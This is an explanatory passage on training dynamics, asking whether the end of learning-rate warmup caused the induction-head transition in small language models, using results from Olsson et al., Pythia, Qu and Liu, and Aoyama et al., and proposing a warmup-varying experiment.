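### What a suite with one schedule can't settle

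The Pythia models offer many sizes, seeds and checkpoints, but these don't make up for the lack of a second schedule. Lesci and colleagues found that the memorisation pattern of the 12-billion-parameter model could be predicted from that of the 410-million-parameter model. Some of that similarity may come from the schedule, which has the same shape at both sizes. Agreement between sizes or seeds therefore doesn't test the schedule's influence.

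*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) identifies a phase transition in Pythia-1B between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, when accuracy on a grammar test rose from about 50% to over 90%. At about 2.1 million tokens per step, this is roughly steps 60 to 1,900. A warmup covering 1% of the run would end at step 1,430, during the transition. OLMo-1B improved in stages, with changes at 2 and 4 billion tokens and a consolidation near 33 billion. Comparing the two models can't isolate the effect of the schedule, because they also differ in data and design.

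The gap between undecayed checkpoints and finished models also affects public suites. In *EvoLM* (2025), checkpoints at 20 and 40 billion tokens from a 160-billion-token run scored consistently lower than models whose schedules ended at those lengths. An ability may therefore appear later in a long run's checkpoints than in a series of shorter, finished runs.

The main obstacle is that all the quantities that might determine when an ability appears rise together. If an ability appears at step 512 in a Pythia-like run with a 1,430-step warmup, at least three explanations fit equally well.

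| What the ability depends on | Value at step 512 | Onset if warmup were twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | 1.07 billion tokens | step 512 |
| Cumulative learning rate | equal to 92 steps at the peak rate | about step 724 |
| Current learning rate | 36% of the peak | step 1,024 |

A small set of runs with a longer warmup could help choose between the rows, provided the ability also appears in a model small enough to retrain. More seeds or denser checkpoints under the same schedule wouldn't help.

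## Did the end of warmup cause the induction-head transition?

The end of warmup probably didn't cause the transition by itself. In the best-known study of this transition, one-layer models went through warmup without forming induction heads, so reaching the end of warmup isn't enough. Warmup may well have affected the timing, though, because by one of the study's two dates for the transition, warmup ended while the heads were forming, and none of the controls changed the warmup.

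### What induction heads do

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Clara Voss" and later "Clara", the head attends to the token that followed the first "Clara" and makes "Voss" more likely. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in the training data.

The usual mechanism needs two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "Voss" also holds information about "Clara". The induction head then attends to positions whose preceding token matches the current one. A standard one-layer model can't do this, because a single head compares the current token only with the earlier tokens, not with what came before them.

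Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked induction heads with a prefix-matching score. They fed each model a repeated sequence of random tokens and measured how much attention each head gave to the token that induction would predict. With a 50-token sequence, position 57 repeats position 7, so an induction head should attend to position 8. A head that puts 80% of its attention on the right positions scores 0.8. To count as an induction head, a head must also make the model more likely to output the token it attends to.

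The second measure, the in-context learning score, describes the whole model. It is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. If those losses are 3.0 and 3.4, the score is −0.4, which means that the extra context helps. A schedule event that lowered the loss equally at both positions would not change the score, but one that had a stronger effect late in the text would.

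### The original finding

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models, each trained once. In models with more than one layer, the gap between the loss at an earlier token position and the loss at a later one grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in a narrow window early in training, and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump, where it fell more steeply than before or after.

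Olsson and colleagues could date the change much more precisely in small models than in large ones. They trained the small models, which had one to six layers, for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens and saved a snapshot every 50 steps, or about every 52 million tokens. For the larger models, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, they had only 14 or 15 snapshots, most of them at step counts that doubled each time. The snapshots around the transition were at about 1.1, 2.1 and, for most of the models, 4.3 billion tokens.

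There is good evidence that the change was real. When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared, from the start of the transition to the end of training. They had no such tests for the larger models, where the evidence is mainly that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved.

The change also made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A head that copies earlier continuations would make this mistake, but it is not obvious that a general reduction in noise would cause it.

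Another plot helps rule out the possibility that the schedule only changed how fast the model moved along the same path. Olsson and colleagues recorded each snapshot's loss on 10,000 tokens and reduced these losses to two dimensions. The path of the snapshots turned sharply during the transition. Time is not an axis of this plot, so a change in speed alone could not have created the turn.

### How the transition overlaps with warmup

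The main text of the 2022 study puts the transition at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens and reports no apparent match with a scheduled change in learning rate, warmup or weight decay. The section on model details puts it at about 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models and lists warmup, which lasts 1.5 billion tokens, as a change that falls within the transition. Neither passage explains why the ranges differ.

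| Window given for the transition | End of warmup, at 1.5 billion tokens | Reduction in weight decay, at about 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 5 billion tokens | 1 billion tokens before the window | at the end of the window |
| 1 to 3 billion tokens | inside the window, a quarter of the way through | 2 billion tokens after the window |

Later work repeats both ranges. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying model internals, gives 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, while a 2026 study of induction-head timing discussed below cites 1 to 3 billion. A reader who sees only the first range would not realize that warmup overlapped with the transition in the small models.

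The overlap is a reason to suspect warmup, but not specifically its end. If a model's induction heads began forming at 1 billion tokens, about 480 steps before warmup finished, the end of warmup can't have started the process. The rising learning rate could still have determined when they formed. However, the range of 1 to 3 billion tokens may cover several models that changed at different times, and some may have begun to change only after warmup.

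The reduction in weight decay at step 4,750 caused a slight deviation in the loss curves of all the small models at exactly that step. It also bent the curves of an internal measure of how strongly attention heads match the current token with the token before each earlier position. The reduction came too late to have started the transition, but it shows that a schedule event can affect both the loss and a measure of induction circuitry without creating the circuit.

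### What the controls rule out

Olsson and colleagues changed the number of layers, the attention mechanism and the training data. The attention change, called a smeared key, lets a single head do the work of two. Attention compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. The modified key at position j is

new key(j) = s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j − 1)

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With s = 0.3, the key is 30% current token and 70% previous token, so the head can search directly for positions that follow a match.

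| Control | Result | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary one-layer model | no transition | the end of warmup produces the jump in any model |
| One-layer model with smeared keys | transition appears | one-layer models lack the jump for some reason unrelated to induction |
| Two-layer model with smeared keys | transition comes earlier | the schedule alone fixes the date |
| Small models trained only on internet books | transition develops in the same way | something peculiar to the original text causes it |

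The first two controls give the strongest evidence together. A one-layer model might differ from a deeper one in many ways, but adding smeared keys makes induction heads easier to form and changes little else. That change was enough to bring the transition back, so whether the transition occurs depends on whether the model can form induction heads.

The two-layer control is the most direct evidence on timing. The smeared-key model and its ordinary counterpart trained in exactly the same way, so a trigger that acted at a fixed step should have affected both at that step. Instead, the smeared-key model reached the transition sooner. The schedule could still influence when the transition happens. If smeared keys make the mechanism easier to learn, the model may need a smaller cumulative learning rate to reach the transition, and so reach it earlier.

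The other models trained on the same data also saw it in the same order, so one unusual stretch of text could have caused the transition in all of them. Changing the dataset controls for this. But agreement between the datasets is little evidence about the effect of warmup unless the warmups differed.

These controls make it very unlikely that the jump is only an artifact of the schedule. But none of them changes the length of warmup, so they can't show whether a shorter warmup would have made the jump happen earlier.

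### What happened when researchers changed the schedule

In a January 2026 blog post, *Emergence of Induction Head Depends on Learning Rate Schedule*, Qu and Liu changed the schedule directly. They trained a two-layer model, similar in shape to one of Olsson's, on a public collection of web text. Their induction score was the highest prefix-matching score of any head on ten random tokens repeated five times, with chance at about 0.1.

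The first three runs each held a different learning rate constant from the first step and continued until the cumulative learning rate reached 3. The next runs added a 100-step warmup to each rate.

| Learning rate after any warmup | Steps needed for a cumulative rate of 3, without warmup | Induction heads without warmup | Induction heads with a 100-step warmup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00006 | 50,000 | no | no |
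| 0.0006 | 5,000 | no | yes |
| 0.006 | 500 | no | no, even after 5,000 steps |

The most informative comparison is the middle row, where both runs had the same learning rate after step 100. The run without warmup had a slightly higher cumulative rate at every step, because the 100-step warmup lowered the total by the equivalent of only 50 steps at the peak rate. By step 5,000, the totals were 3.00 without warmup and 2.97 with it. If only the cumulative rate mattered, the run without warmup should have formed induction heads first, but it formed none in 5,000 steps.

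The first 100 steps therefore had a lasting effect. One plausible reason is that full-size steps from random initial weights left the model with weights from which induction heads are hard to learn. That would fit the earlier finding that warmup helps networks tolerate a high peak learning rate. Comparing the two runs' losses would help show whether the early steps harmed induction specifically or training in general.

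The other rows show that warmup isn't always enough. At a learning rate of 0.00006, adding warmup made no difference, and at 0.006 the rate was apparently too high with or without it. The cumulative rate can't explain this pattern because it doesn't reflect whether individual steps are too large for the model to build or keep a particular mechanism.

Qu and Liu also varied the length of the warmup to a learning rate of 0.0006, and 100 steps gave the fastest emergence of the lengths they tried. Under the cumulative-rate formula, no warmup should have been fastest. The formula may still roughly predict the time of emergence among warmups that train the model successfully, but it can't predict which warmups will do so.

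Learning-rate decay had little effect. With a 100-step warmup followed by cosine decay, induction heads still appeared at a peak rate of 0.0006 and still failed to appear at 0.006. Qu and Liu argue that decay hardly changes the final cumulative rate, but that depends on how far the rate fell during the run. If it fell from 0.0006 to a tenth of that by step 5,000, the cumulative rate would be about 1.65 instead of 2.97. Induction heads would then have needed at most about half the cumulative rate that the constant-rate run reached without forming any.

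These results show that the schedule can determine whether induction heads form within a given training time, but not that the end of warmup triggers them. A run that forms no induction heads in 5,000 steps might still form them later. Qu and Liu's blog post, which they call an early exploration, covers one small model, apparently with a single run for each setting, so some of the differences could come from chance. Their 100-step warmup was also much shorter than the roughly 1,430-step warmup in Olsson's small models.

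### What else sets the onset

The number of tokens in each update has a large effect on timing. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens each, with different batch sizes and context lengths. They divided each prefix-matching curve into three straight segments and took the first bend as the onset. Across 35 models, including six Pythia models, the onset in steps was close to

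573,800 ÷ (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Model size made no significant difference. Six of the configurations also gave similar onsets with three different seeds.

All the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained had the same kind of schedule, with warmup over the first 1% of the run, a peak rate of 0.0005 and cosine decay. Since every run covered a billion tokens, warmup always ended at 10 million tokens. The formula gives these onsets for a context length of 1,024 tokens:

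| Batch size | End of warmup | Predicted onset | Predicted onset in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | step 2,441 | about step 4,670 | 19 million |
| 16 | step 610 | about step 2,800 | 46 million |
| 128 | step 76 | about step 1,300 | 170 million |
| 512 | step 19 | about step 780 | 407 million |

The token count at onset varies by a factor of more than 20, while the end of warmup stays in the same place. The number of steps between them also varies. The end of warmup is therefore unlikely to be an immediate trigger in these models. But Aoyama and colleagues never varied warmup by itself, so their experiments can't show how much its length matters.

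For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives an onset at about step 390. A warmup over 1% of the run would last until step 1,430, so induction heads would start forming long before it ended. The public checkpoints on either side of the estimated onset are at steps 256 and 512, so the exact step is uncertain.

The formula fits Olsson's small models less well. Their batches contained about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens, so it predicts an onset near step 360, or 0.37 billion tokens, well before the reported start at 1 billion. Warmup could explain the gap, because a mechanism that needs 360 steps at the peak rate would appear at about step 1,010 under Olsson's long warmup, or after about 1.06 billion tokens. This agreement is suggestive but may be a coincidence, because the context length is outside the range used to fit the formula, the data and peak rates may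 differ, and Pythia's long warmup needed no such correction.

The training data also determine whether induction heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which they controlled how often a token reappeared and how reliably the same token followed it again. When 10% of tokens were repeats, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed only 10% or 20% of the time. In natural text, more repetition made the heads' scores rise more steeply without significantly changing when the rise began. A change in the data mix could therefore make the transition look sharper without changing when it starts.

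### Why the transition can be abrupt without a schedule event

An induction head works only when several parts work together. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) used artificial data to identify smaller circuits that have to develop first, and found that they help explain how the data affect when the head forms. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a small model's learning on an artificial task to 19 quantities. Three of them grow large and together form the induction head. One attends to the preceding item, one finds the matching label and one outputs it. Their growth drives the drop in loss. Without the other 16, the head still emerges, and slightly sooner.

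A toy calculation shows why such a mechanism can appear suddenly at a constant learning rate. Suppose it has three parts, each starting with a strength of 0.01 and growing at a rate equal to the product of the other two strengths. The strength of the ability is the product of all three.

| Cumulative learning rate | Strength of each part | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.000008 |
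| 90 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 98 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 |

Almost all of the visible improvement comes in the last 10% of the time, because each part learns slowly until the others are useful. The jump doesn't require a schedule event, although a longer warmup would still delay it.

### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to retrain Olsson's two-layer model with several warmup lengths and leave everything else unchanged. As in the earlier Pythia-like example, doubling the warmup would distinguish three explanations. If the timing depends on the amount of text, induction heads that begin to form at 1 billion tokens would still do so. They would start at about 1.4 billion if it depends on the cumulative learning rate, and at 2 billion if it depends on the current rate. Snapshots every 50 steps are frequent enough to distinguish these outcomes.

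Retraining a small model with closely spaced checkpoints is practical. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained Pythia-14M and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps, because the public checkpoints were too sparse between steps 1,000 and 10,000 to follow induction heads as they formed. Repeating this setup with two or three different warmups would show whether the onset moves. The experiment should also train an ordinary one-layer model on each schedule, so any bend caused by the warmup alone would be visible in a model that can't form induction heads.
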